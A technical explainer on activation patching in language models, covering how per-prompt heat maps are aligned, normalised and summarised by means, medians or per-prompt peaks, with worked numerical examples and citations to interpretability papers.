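# Combining activation-patching heat maps across prompts: peak cells, means and medians

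## What a patching heat map measures for one prompt and for many

Activation patching tests which internal states of a neural network affect a given output. A researcher runs a language model on two inputs that lead to different answers, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every layer and every input word gives a grid of numbers, which papers usually print as a heat map. The method, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Researchers there usually use it for localisation, which means showing that one or a few places in the network carry most of the information behind a behaviour.

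Each heat map covers one prompt. Claims in papers are about behaviours, such as recalling facts or counting letters, so researchers have to combine dozens or thousands of maps into one result. Two careful researchers can combine the same maps and name different places, or report very different strengths for the same place.

### One prompt, one map

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to the vector at every position: the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on one position at a time. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the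 residual stream at the last position, after the last layer. A layer and a position together identify each state in the residual stream.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

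1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and one position the researcher overwrites the state with the saved clean one and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there.

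If the model now gives "Paris" a higher probability, the copied state was enough to restore some of the clean behaviour. The researcher then repeats the third run for every layer and position, replacing one state at a time. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model needs 480 patched runs, and each fills one cell of the map. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions match.

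"Leaning towards Paris" needs a number. The common choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 5 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. The gap between the runs is 8. If a patch brings the score up to 1, its raw effect is 1 − (−3) = 4. Dividing the raw effect by the gap gives the restoration:

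R = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 4 / 8 = 0.5

The patch has recovered half of the gap. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it fully restored the clean score. R can also fall outside that range. For example, a patched score of −4 gives −0.125, and a patched score of 6 gives 1.125. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which applies the same ratio to models that read values off bar charts, does not clip such results. The ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small.

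The other common score, the probability of the correct token, can give a different result for the same patch. If "Paris" and "Rome" shared all the probability between them, logit differences of 5, −3 and 1 would correspond to probabilities for "Paris" of 99.3%, 4.7% and 73.1%, and R would be 0.72 instead of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. When scores disagree, they trust the logit difference most. But a patch that merely damages the model can also raise the logit difference, by lowering the wrong answer's logit, and so look like a recovery.

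The set-up fixes the values of some cells in advance. Positions before the first changed token hold identical states in both runs, so patching them has no effect. Restoring the last layer at the last position always gives R = 1, because the model's answer is computed from that state. A map of the Eiffel Tower prompt will therefore be bright near the subject in the early layers and at the final token in the late ones, largely regardless of how the model works. The useful information is in how and where the brightness moves from the subject to the final token.

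### The averaged maps of Meng and colleagues

The practice of averaging such maps across prompts comes largely from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*. They studied how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts such as which sport Megan Rapinoe plays. They sampled 1,000 statements that the model completes correctly and used the probability of the correct word as the score. For the corrupted run, they kept the prompt unchanged but added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they drew ten samples for each statement. On average, this cut the probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%, a gap of about 18.5 points. With much weaker noise, the gap was too small for them to detect the effects of single states.

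Statements differ in length, and the fourth token may belong to the subject in one and to the verb in another, so Meng and colleagues grouped tokens by role before averaging. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023), a later study of whether models rely on their prompt or on their memory, lists nearly the same six roles: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, the tokens that follow, and the last token of the prompt. The result is one map with a row for each role and a column for each layer, where each cell is an average over all the statements.

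Two regions of that map stand out. One is at the last token of the subject, peaking around layer 15. According to the paper's appendix, restoring that single state raises the average probability to 15.0%, which closes about 35% of the gap. The main text gives a different figure for the same cell, an average effect of 8.7 points, or about 47% of the gap. The other region is at the final token in the late layers. There the probability returns to 27.0%, as it must, because the model computes its prediction from the final token's last-layer state. Restoring only the attention output at the final token is more informative. Doing so for ten consecutive layers centred on layer 32 raises the probability to 16.5%, which closes about 43% of the gap.

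Meng and colleagues had expected the late region, but the early one was new. It led them to hypothesize that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Later papers also averaged their maps across prompts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by Meng, Bau and others, repeated the maps on GPT-J and again found strong MLP effects at the last subject token. It also found an effect of early attention that was absent in GPT-2 XL. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) increased the number of roles to eleven because its prompts included a context passage. It averaged over the prompts of each template (a fixed sentence frame with slots for words that change) and over all the templates.

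The account of factual recall has held up less well than the averaging. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with swapped subjects, on 145 pairs of prompts, the clear MLP peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They do not call the noise results illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks they saw sharper peaks with swapped tokens. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the idea that MLP weights store facts is an oversimplification at best. They also found that the roles of MLPs and attention were divided more idiosyncratically than originally hypothesized.

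More recently, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for minimal sets of layers that must process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. Using 2,000 prompts per model, they found sets that averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers in between. In more than 80% of cases, a second, deeper set also worked. It is still unknown whether the models use the second set when nobody intervenes, but either way a single bright spot in an averaged map is a poor summary of such a process.

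Not all of the original 1,000 statements followed the average either. In examples that Meng and colleagues printed, the decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric", and the title "Madame" for Madame de Montesson.

### What one cell shows

A restoration of 0.8 in a cell means only that, with this clean prompt, this corrupted prompt and this score, putting back that one state recovers 80% of the gap.

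The choice of contrast matters because patching detects only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can find the states that distinguish Merkel from Biden. But any part of the model that determines that the answer should be a country does the same thing in both runs, so it doesn't show up on the heat map, however important it is.

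A high value also doesn't show that the cell is necessary. Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. To test whether the model needs the state, the researcher copies a corrupted state into the clean run and looks for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that these tests can give opposite answers. If a behaviour needs component A or component B, restoring either one brings it back, so both cells are bright even though the model could lose either one and still produce the behaviour. If the behaviour needs A and B together, restoring only one has no effect, so both cells are dark even though both components are necessary.

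A bright cell shows that restoring a state recovers the answer, but that state may not be where the model computes it, because a restored state already includes the results of clean computation in all the layers below. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron one layer up combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the answer, and the map doesn't show that the head contributed. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that activation patching locates where information becomes causally effective during a run, and that finding its source in the model's parameters takes a different method.

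Meng and colleagues met this problem when they tried to split their states into parts. Restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect, and they had to restore the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to see a clear one. The peak at layer 15 therefore doesn't show that layer 15 recalls the fact. Their evidence for the MLPs' role came from a further experiment, in which they froze the MLPs at the last subject token in the corrupted state and repeated the patching. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect while states in higher layers kept it, which suggests that the MLPs in between contribute to the recall.

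The restorations in a map can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. The residual stream carries most of its content from each layer to the next, so ten neighbouring cells can each have a restoration of 0.8.

### From many maps to one claim

Getting from a stack of maps to a sentence about a model takes three steps. The researcher aligns and normalises the maps, so that a given cell means the same thing in each and prompts with large and small gaps become comparable. The researcher also summarises across prompts, for instance with a mean, and selects the cell or cells to report. Papers do not all take the steps in the same order, and the order changes the answer. An invented example with two prompts and two cells is enough to show it:

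| | Gap | Raw effect, cell A | Raw effect, cell B | R, cell A | R, cell B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 6 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Normalising the effects, averaging them across prompts and then selecting the best cell gives cell A, with a restoration of 0.55. Averaging the raw effects and then dividing by the mean gap gives cell B, with 3.1 / 6 = 0.52, because prompt 1 has the larger gap and dominates the sum. Selecting the best cell for each prompt and then averaging their restorations gives (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75, which is not the average for any single cell.

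The percentages of the gap given above for GPT-2 XL are of the second kind, averages divided by averages. The appendix by Meng and colleagues also includes results for choosing the peak after averaging over statements and for choosing it in each statement before averaging. At the last subject token, the best single layer for the statements as a group raises the average probability to 15.0%. If each statement may have its own best layer at that token, the average is 19.5%, or about 60% of the gap instead of 35%. For runs of ten MLP outputs, where the position may also vary between statements, the two figures are 15.0% and 23.6%. The lower figure in each pair is for one fixed place in the model, while the higher one is the typical best case for a single statement, wherever that occurs.

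Papers currently use both orders. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, computes restoration for each component and position and averages it across templates and token lengths. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), on how models process positive and negative sentiment, records each prompt's top layer and largest patching effect, and bases its main finding on the distribution of top layers. A peak of 0.6 is a different measurement in each kind of paper, and it is easier to reach when the peak is taken separately for each prompt.

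## Aligning positions and normalising effects before combining maps

Layers are easy to align across prompts because layer 15 is the same part of the model for every prompt. Comparing models of different depths takes a conversion, so *Inside VLM Chart Reading* plots its 28-layer and 36-layer models against the fraction of total depth. Positions are harder to match, and the effects also need a common scale. Researchers tend to leave both choices to an appendix, although either one can easily double a reported restoration.

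### Matching positions

For each pair of prompts, the researcher has to decide which position in the corrupted prompt receives the state from a given position in the clean one. The researcher also has to decide which cells to average together across pairs.

Uniform prompts avoid both problems. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. The model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so every prompt with two two-digit numbers has 36 tokens, and the numbers always end at tokens 29 and 33. Maps from these prompts line up without grouping, but the result covers only one sentence frame and numbers of one length.

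*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models cope with damaged prompts, patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because the other kinds of damage change the token count. It also excludes any remaining pair whose token counts differ. A misspelling often splits a word into more tokens, so the misspellings that remain may be unusual.

Most behaviours need more varied prompts than that, so positions have to be grouped in some way. For short factual statements, the usual choice is the token roles that Meng and colleagues used, but other tasks need their own groups. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which studies letter counting, groups positions into those before, at and after the word or letter that changes. When both change, it adds a group for the positions between them. This works because the letter comes before the word in all the paper's templates.

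A role label helps only if every prompt has that role. A one-token subject has no middle token, and its first token is also its last. The row for middle subject tokens therefore averages over fewer prompts than the row for last subject tokens, and only over prompts with longer subjects. Part of any difference between the two rows may come from this difference in prompts rather than from token position.

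Long prompts often can't be aligned token by token. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting sources in a workplace message thread. They restored clean states over seven semantic regions of the prompt. A region such as "the analyst's description of the method" exists in every thread, even if its wording and length vary. But a bright region may contain dozens of tokens, so the map can't be used to identify a single one.

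Interpolation tries to keep the resolution of single tokens. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked a small Qwen model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Their prompts have fixed headings such as TASK, CONSTRAINT and ACTION. These headings serve as anchors, together with finer markers at the option labels, rewards and times. Between two anchors, the method matches positions in proportion. If a section runs from a₁ to a₂ in one prompt and from b₁ to b₂ in the other, position p goes to

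p′ = b₁ + (p − a₁) / (a₂ − a₁) × (b₂ − b₁)

If a section covers positions 40 to 60 in one prompt and 30 to 40 in the other, position 50 maps to 35 and position 51 maps to 35.5. No token sits at 35.5, so after rounding, position 51 shares a destination with one of its neighbours. The aligned map has one cell per token, but its real resolution is somewhat coarser, because nothing ensures that two words with the same function align unless a marker is right beside them.

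The method fails when one prompt has a section that the other lacks. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give an example in which the clean prompt has 166 tokens, including a 24-token sentence at positions 83 to 106 that sets a time horizon of eight months. The corrupted prompt omits that sentence and has 142 tokens. The model takes $20,000 in six months when the sentence is present and prefers $500,000 in ten years when it is absent. The sentence's tokens have no counterpart in the corrupted prompt, so the alignment maps them onto the ACTION section, which has different content.

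This makes the position results for that pair hard to interpret. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied clean states into the corrupted run, recovery peaked near the response, around position 130. When they copied corrupted states into the clean run, the damage peaked around positions 95 to 105, inside the deadline sentence. They conclude that the model stores the deadline in one place and reads it in another. They may well be right, but the alignment could also produce some of this asymmetry. Overwriting the deadline with states from another section would damage any run that depends on the deadline, whereas copying the deadline's states into the ACTION section puts them where they would not normally occur. A corrupted prompt with a different deadline, instead of none, would avoid this ambiguity by keeping the deadline section in both prompts.

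### Roles that cover several tokens

When a role or region covers more than one token, the researcher has to combine several states into one cell. Suppose a subject has three tokens, and patching them one at a time gives restorations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The cell could hold the average, 0.3, or the largest value, 0.7. It could also hold the restoration from patching all three tokens at once, which can't be calculated from the single-token values.

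Patching the tokens together measures how much the whole phrase restores at that layer. This is the only one of the three options that detects joint effects between tokens. If the model needs two states at once, patching either alone may restore nothing, while patching both restores everything. But the value tends to grow with the size of the region. Restoring the residual stream at every position of a layer gives a restoration of 1 at every layer, since everything later follows from those states. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore patch the residual stream at a single position. For attention and MLP outputs, which are only additions to the stream, they report both the last token alone and all 34 tokens of a prompt together.

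*Inside VLM Chart Reading* illustrates how much region size can matter. In one test, it changes the height of a bar and patches the image tokens around the bar's top. Patching every token that overlaps the changed area gives a mean restoration of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL. With the same model and charts, expanding each selected token to the surrounding three-by-three block raises the mean to 0.91. Restoration for the unchanged body of the bar also rises, from 0.33 to 0.42. The top still has higher restoration than the body, and the paper confirms this on cases where the top region has no more tokens than the body. But if the 0.78 and 0.91 came from different papers, a reader could easily attribute the difference to the models.

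The average of the single-token effects describes a typical token in the phrase, but it depends on length in the opposite direction. If one token has a restoration of 0.7 and the others have none, the average is 0.35 for a two-token name and 0.1 for a seven-token name. The same happens with broad position groups. In the last layer, restoration is 1 at the final token and 0 everywhere else, so a group called "after the word" would average 0.2 with five tokens and 0.1 with ten.

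Taking the largest single-token effect avoids this dilution. The cell then shows that some token in the phrase restores at least this much, though it may be a different token in each prompt. Longer phrases are also more likely to produce a high value by chance. If the tokens have no real effect and their measured values are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest value will be 0.06 on average for a two-token phrase and 0.13 for a six-token phrase.

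*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a compromise. It weights each score by its own absolute size, so that near-zero scores don't dilute strong ones:

weighted mean = Σ |s| × s / Σ |s|

For the three-token subject, the weighted mean is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49) / 0.9 = 0.57, which is closer to the largest value than to the average. In the last-layer example it is exactly 1, however many tokens follow the word. This weighting is a sensible way to summarise positions, but the paper also applies it across templates, where it is harder to defend. If four templates score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the plain mean is 0.3 and the weighted mean is 0.7, although three of the four templates show almost no effect.

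### The output score and the corruption

A map also depends on which score the researcher measures and how they corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices in 2023. In their factual-recall test, the MLP peak was smaller when they swapped subjects than when they added noise. They also used a task whose circuit earlier research had identified, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They patched one attention head at a time, averaged the effects over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

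The detected heads changed with the method, and no combination of methods recovered the whole circuit. With probability as the score, swapping names revealed three of the four heads in one class of the known circuit, while adding noise revealed two. In another class, adding noise revealed one of two heads and swapping names revealed neither. Noise also made one early head look harmful, contrary to earlier evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur with ordinary text, but they call their evidence for this tentative.

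The choice of score mattered most for heads that work against the right answer. With swapped names, the logit difference revealed both known heads of this kind, while probability revealed only one. This is probably because a probability of 0.02 in the corrupted run can fall by at most 0.02, while a logit has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapped tokens and the logit difference.

Later papers have mostly kept the logit difference, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* further supports this choice by noting that the logit difference is linear in the final residual stream, so the direct contributions of separate components add up. A third candidate, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from that of the clean run. Zhang and Nanda also tested it, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*,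 report numerical problems with it.

In the newer work, Hindupur and colleagues give a case where the obvious choice of answers to compare would mislead. The model must find the maximum of 99 and 61 in the clean prompt, and of 12 and 61 in the corrupted prompt. A successful patch makes the model answer 12, not 99, because the copied state carries the information that the first number is the larger one. They therefore score 12 against 61, since a patch that merely carried the value 99 across could raise the score for 99 but not for 12. Because 12 is not a possible answer to the clean prompt, the clean score can be negative. They use the gap only as a rough unit of size, so a restoration of 0.6 on their scale does not mean 60% of the way back to the clean answer.

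If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a score based on the first token of the answer can't separate 42 from 47. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and compares the totals.

The difference between two answers' scores also doesn't show which score changed. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer, each divided by its own gap. The separate scores make it easy to detect a patch that only lowers the wrong answer's score.

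Finally, each average must use only one direction of patching, because restoring clean states and inserting corrupted ones are different tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. The two are easy to mix by accident when both prompts are ordinary sentences. In one experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the model classifies a goal as short-term or long-term, and either prompt of a pair could count as the clean one. Swapping the labels turns a recovery experiment into a damage experiment, so assigning them at random across a data set would average two different kinds of map together. Rios-Sialer and colleagues keep the two directions separate and don't assume that the model treats "short" and "long" symmetrically.

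### When the gap is small

A single prompt with a small gap can dominate an average of restorations. Consider one cell in four prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Recovered amount | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Restoration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The mean of the four ratios is 4.5 / 4 = 1.125, which would suggest that the patch more than restores the clean behaviour. The median is 0.5. Dividing the sum of the recovered amounts by the sum of the gaps gives 6.6 / 12.2 = 0.54.

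Prompt 4 recovered the least, at 0.6 logits, which is less than a third of what the other prompts recovered. It dominates the mean only because its gap is so small. Any patch disturbs the logits a little for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A disturbance of 0.2 logits shifts the ratio by 0.05 if the gap is 4, and by 1 if the gap is 0.2.

The ratio of sums is more stable because it weights each prompt by its gap. The recovered amount of a prompt is its gap times its restoration, so

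Σ recovered / Σ gap = Σ (gap × restoration) / Σ gap

Prompts 1 to 3 each get 4 / 12.2, or 33%, of the weight, and prompt 4 gets 1.6%. If every prompt had the same true restoration and equally large disturbances, the most precise estimate would instead weight each prompt by the square of its gap, as a regression line through the origin does. That estimate is 0.50 in this example.

The mean of ratios describes the average prompt, while the ratio of sums describes the total gap. If half the prompts come from a template with gaps of 12 and half from a template with gaps of 3, the ratio of sums gives the first template 80% of the weight. Dividing by the sum of the gaps also leaves the ranking of cells by raw effect unchanged, because that sum is the same for every cell as long as they all use the same prompts.

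Wu and colleagues show how extreme such ratios can get. They study a related measure for circuits, which are subsets of the model's internal connections. They let a circuit respond to the clean input, hold all other connections at their corrupted values, and divide the resulting change in the score by the change in the full model. A perfect circuit has a ratio of 1, and a circuit's unfaithfulness is the distance of its ratio from 1. The denominator is the same kind of gap as in patching, but the numerator comes from hundreds of connections at once rather than one cell.

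They tested GPT-2 small on choosing singular or plural verbs. Most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness, but one prompt reached about 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, and adding more connections raised it to around 80. Averaging across prompts doesn't explain these values, because they selected a separate circuit for each prompt. The extreme values usually occurred when the gap was near zero. When they measured the difference between circuit and model without dividing by the gap, the trend reversed, and the error tended to be larger for prompts with larger gaps. So a value of 20 doesn't mean that the circuit's output was wildly wrong, since an error of 0.2 in probability divided by a gap of 0.01 is 20.

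Wu and colleagues also found that the effect was spread over more connections on prompts with smaller gaps. As the behaviour gets stronger, the important connections contribute much more and the minor ones barely change. They checked these trends on three tasks and two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. If the same is roughly true of cells in a patching map, any method that favours large gaps will tend to make a behaviour look more localised than it is on a typical prompt. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but it means that using the ratio of sums could change how localised a behaviour appears, as well as fixing a technical problem.

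### Filtering, clipping and raw effects

The example with four prompts shows how far the common remedies differ:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 1.125 |
| Median of the ratios | 0.50 |
| Ratio of the sums | 0.54 |
| Mean after dropping gaps below 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Mean after clipping each ratio to 0–1 | 0.625 |
| Mean weighted by each ratio's absolute size | 2.17 |

In the last row, the formula from *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes an outlier worse. The paper would avoid this result because it first drops pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less and pairs whose clean score is not positive.

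Dropping pairs with small gaps is common. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, patched a model that predicts the next symbol in a random sequence. They generated 256 pairs and removed about one in ten for having small gaps, which left 229. The gap depends only on the clean and corrupted runs, so a researcher can set the threshold before patching, when the map can't influence the choice. The threshold can greatly affect the mean. In the example above, the mean is 0.5 with a threshold of 0.5 but stays at 1.125 with a threshold of 0.1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports that none of its gaps is below 0.000001, which rules out division by zero but not division by very small gaps.

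That paper avoids small gaps mainly through a different filter, which keeps only pairs in which both of its models read both charts correctly and the two answers differ. A model that is right on both charts prefers a different answer on each, so the score normally changes sign and the gap is small only if the model is nearly undecided both times. For most edits this filter removes few pairs, since each model reads about 95% of them correctly. When the edit changes the scale of the axis, however, Qwen2.5-VL is right on both charts in only 72% of pairs. The map then describes only successful readings, as the paper states, and would not show a different mechanism in the remaining cases.

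Some tasks barely need a filter. In the goal-classification task, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the 160 of 200 pairs that the model answered correctly, and the average gaps for different kinds of goal were about 22 to 28 logits. Hindupur and colleagues had average gaps of 10 to 13 logits, but their three-digit data still included a few pairs with a gap of zero or less. A negative gap is worse than a small one because it reverses the sign of the restoration. If the gap is −1, a patch that raises the score by 2 logits gets a restoration of −2.

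Clipping each restoration to the range from 0 to 1 looks harmless, but it puts a floor under the whole map. Take a cell with no effect, where the measured restorations are normal noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their true mean is 0. Clipping turns the negative half into zeros and leaves the positive half, which averages 0.08, so the mean of the clipped values is

0.1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.04

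Adding more prompts doesn't remove this error, because it is a bias. The bias is larger in cells with more noise, so the noisiest parts of the map look the most important. A cell with no true effect and a standard deviation of 0.3 would get 0.12. Taking absolute values doubles the bias. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* reports the mean absolute change in the logit, and by that measure pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 averages 0.08.

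Clipping also discards real effects. If a cell's effect is 0.3 in half of the prompts and −0.3 in the other half, its mean is 0, but clipping each prompt first gives a mean of 0.15. In their deadline example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that restoring the residual stream around layers 24 and 25 gave values of about 1.4, meaning that the patched model favoured the early reward more strongly than the clean model did. Clipping would have reduced these values to 1, making them look like full recovery. If a colour scale has to stop at 0 and 1, clipping the finished average is much safer than clipping the individual prompts.

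Pradhan and Goley chose a milder treatment because some of their denominators were close to zero. They winsorised their curves at the 5th and 95th percentiles, replacing any value beyond those percentiles with the value at the nearer one. Values above 1 can remain, and symmetric noise stays centred on zero. Winsorising does little when too many ratios are bad. For example, if 10% of the prompts have tiny gaps and all their ratios are too high, the 95th percentile is itself a bad ratio.

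*Inside VLM Chart Reading* leaves the scores unclipped, as do Hindupur and colleagues, so the mean includes overshoots and negative effects. This works well when the gaps are large, but when they are small, a few prompts can dominate the mean.

The remaining option is to report the raw effect without dividing by the gap. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) does this when it patches attention heads in prompts that list word pairs, such as opposites, and reports the change in the probability of the right answer. A small gap can't inflate this number, but the number is difficult to interpret without knowing the gap. A rise of 0.1 is a full recovery if corruption lowered the probability by 0.1, but a minor one if corruption lowered it by 0.9. If a paper reports both the mean raw effect and the mean gap for the same prompts, readers can divide the first by the second to get the ratio of sums. In the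 four-prompt example, the means are 1.65 and 3.05 logits, which again gives 0.54.

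## Choosing between the mean, the median and the per-prompt peak

Once the maps share positions and a scale, each cell holds one restoration value per prompt, and the researcher has to summarize those values. Papers do this in several ways, and the results can differ by a factor of four on the same data. The summaries measure different things, and only some of them describe a fixed place in the model.

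### Five prompts, three cells

Take five prompts and three cells, and suppose that the restorations are exact, with no measurement noise:

| | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Per-prompt peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
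| Median | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Share above 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 100% |

Write Rᵢ(c) for the restoration of prompt i at cell c, and N for the number of prompts. The summaries are then:

- The mean at a cell is Σᵢ Rᵢ(c) / N. Computing it for every cell gives the mean map.
- The median at a cell is the middle value after sorting the prompts by Rᵢ(c), or the midpoint of the two middle values if N is even.
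- The peak of the mean map is the largest of the cell means, here 0.42.
- The mean of the per-prompt peaks takes the largest value in each prompt first and averages afterwards, which gives 0.86. The median of the per-prompt peaks is 0.90.
- The share above a threshold t is the fraction of prompts for which Rᵢ(c) is greater than t.

In each prompt, patching one state restores most of the behaviour, but that state is A in two prompts, B in two and C in one. The best fixed cell restores 0.42 on average, and the median is 0.20 at every cell. A reader who saw only the per-prompt peak of 0.86 would probably conclude that the same state restores most of the behaviour in every prompt.

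A claim that a behaviour is localised to a particular cell needs to be supported by a number calculated for that cell. The mean of the per-prompt peaks supports a different claim, that for most prompts some single state restores most of the behaviour. This can be useful to know, because if the peaks were all low, the researcher would have to patch several states together to recover the behaviour in any prompt.

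Papers also use per-prompt peaks in less obvious ways. In one test, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) chooses its candidate layers on other cases but still picks the best layer and position within each case.

A prompt's peak depends on which cells the researcher searches. The last layer at the last position always gives 1, so a search over the whole map returns at least 1 for every prompt. If the two prompts differ in a single token, restoring that token's embedding also gives 1. The researcher has to exclude these cells and report the exclusion. Adding cells can raise a prompt's peak but never lower it, so a peak over 480 cells isn't comparable with one over six token roles at a few layers.

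A high peak also does not show that the effect is concentrated. A prompt with ten layers at 0.8 has the same peak as a prompt with one layer at 0.8 and zero elsewhere. *Negative Before Positive* seems to miss this. It correlates each prompt's largest raw effect with the prompt's gap. For bad news, the rank correlations in three models lie between −0.49 and −0.68 (negative because bad news has negative gaps), and the paper concludes that a single layer dominates. For good news, they lie between 0.11 and 0.37, and the paper infers that processing is diffuse. But a larger gap leaves more to recover, whether one layer or ten can recover it. Counting the layers that reach, say, half of the prompt's peak would test concentration more directly.

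### Why the mean of the peaks is never below the peak of the means

The gap between 0.86 and 0.42 comes from the order of the two operations, and its direction is always the same. Choose any fixed cell c. In every prompt, the highest restoration is at least as large as the restoration at c:

maxₖ Rᵢ(k) ≥ Rᵢ(c)

Averaging both sides over the prompts keeps the inequality:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ Rᵢ(k) ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ(c)

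On each prompt, the peak is at least as large as the restoration at any given cell, so the mean of the peaks is at least as large as the mean at that cell. That is true of the cell with the highest mean too, so the mean of the peaks is at least as large as the peak of the mean map. This holds even when some restorations are negative or above 1.

The mean of the per-prompt peaks equals the peak of the mean map only if one cell has the highest restoration in every prompt, alone or tied. Let c be the highest cell of the mean map. The difference between the two values is then the average of maxₖ Rᵢ(k) − Rᵢ(c) over prompts. None of these terms can be negative, so the average is zero only if every term is zero, which means c has the highest restoration in every prompt.

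Each of these terms is the amount a prompt loses when the researcher patches the common cell instead of the prompt's own best cell. For cell A the losses are 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0.8, which average 0.44, the difference between 0.86 and 0.42. In Meng and colleagues' GPT-2 XL results, moving from each statement's own best layer to a common one lost about 40% of the recovery at the last subject token. Some of that loss will be measurement noise, because the highest of many noisy values tends to be too high.

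Even without noise, the mean of the per-prompt peaks can be much larger than the peak of the mean map. If a map has 20 cells and each cell fully restores a different twentieth of the prompts, with no effect on the others, the mean of the peaks is 1 and the peak of the mean map is 0.05.

The same inequality holds for medians, since replacing every value in a list with one at least as large can't lower the median. But the condition for equality is weaker than it is for means, because the two medians can be equal even when the prompts don't all peak at the same cell. Suppose two cells have restorations of (0.5, 0.1) in two prompts and (0.1, 0.9) in a third. The median of the peaks is 0.5, and so is the median at the first cell, although the third prompt peaks at the second cell.

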